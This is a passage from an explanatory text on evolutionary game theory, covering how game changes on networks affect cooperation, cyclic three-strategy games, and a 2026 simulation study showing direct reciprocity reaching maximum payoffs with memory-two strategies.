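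On networks, game changes can favour cooperation even when neither game alone would. In one network with hubs and a cost of 1, a fixed donation game favours cooperators only if the benefit is above about 9.92. When the benefits of the two games differ by 1, the larger benefit, b₁, only has to exceed 6.84, so benefits of 7 and 6 are enough. For the snowdrift game, game changes again raised the threshold. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in networks of real contacts, including grooming among primates and friendships in a karate club.

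Their conclusion that game changes hinder cooperation in the snowdrift game depends on comparing them with always playing the better game. Compared with always playing the worse game, game changes raise R and leave the other payoffs unchanged, which helps cooperators in both games. If mutation is possible, b₂ doesn't affect which strategy is more common in the long run in the snowdrift game, because it adds the same amount to S and T.

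### More strategies and memory

A game with two strategies has one pair of signs to check, but a game with three has a pair for each of its three pairings, and the pairwise results may not combine into a simple ranking. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each strategy beats one rival and loses to the other. Such a cycle is hard to assemble one mutant at a time, because paper normally replaces rock before scissors appear.

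Tarnita and Traulsen show that unequal growth rates can remove this obstacle. In their example, each individual lowers its own type's growth rate by 1, lowers the growth rate of the type it beats by 2.3, and raises the growth rate of the type it loses to by 0.3. If all intrinsic growth rates are 1, paper alone reaches a density of 1, and rock then declines at a rate of 1.3. If rock's intrinsic growth rate is 2.5, it grows at a rate of 0.2 instead. Rock and paper then coexist, and scissors can invade the mixture.

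In a repeated game, players can base their choices on earlier rounds, which allows many more strategies. If a player remembers one round, there are four possible histories, and a strategy specifies the probability of cooperating after each. With two rounds there are sixteen histories. Even if every probability has to be close to 0 or 1, there are 16 strategies with a memory of one round and 65,536 with a memory of two. One can still use R, S, T and P to calculate how each pair of strategies performs, but the payoff matrix is much larger, and the signs of u and v no longer summarise it.

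In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated the evolution of such strategies in all four types of game. Each individual played an indefinitely repeated game with a few random partners. It then either switched to a random new strategy or compared payoffs with another individual and possibly copied it. With a population of 1,000, a mutation rate of 1% and a memory of two rounds, average payoffs reached the maximum in all 289 games he tested, whether through steady cooperation or taking turns. In the donation game, cooperation evolved even when the cost was 99.7% of the benefit.

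In earlier studies, by contrast, cooperation in repeated games often required a low cost. Nowak attributes the difference mainly to population size and mutation. Mutation supplies strategies similar to tit for tat, which can invade a population of defectors. In a large population it also maintains a variety of cooperative strategies, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation that would let defectors return. With only 100 individuals, payoffs stayed low in many prisoner's dilemmas. The result also requires selection that is neither very weak nor extremely strong, and mutations that often produce probabilities near 0 or 1.

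A memory of one round was enough in the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and harmony games, but not in many games with the signs of snowdrift. The failures occurred when both S and T exceeded R, as in Leader and Battle of the Sexes, where players do best by taking turns. Players can swap roles every round or keep the same roles until an occasional error changes them. Strategies that keep the same roles usually spread first because they do better against random opponents. But they are vulnerable to variants whose players try harder to get the better role. When two such players meet, both often choose the same action and get low payoffs. Efficient role-swapping strategies cannot invade once these variants are common. With a memory of two rounds, Nowak found stable, efficient strategies of both kinds, and evolution always reached one of them.
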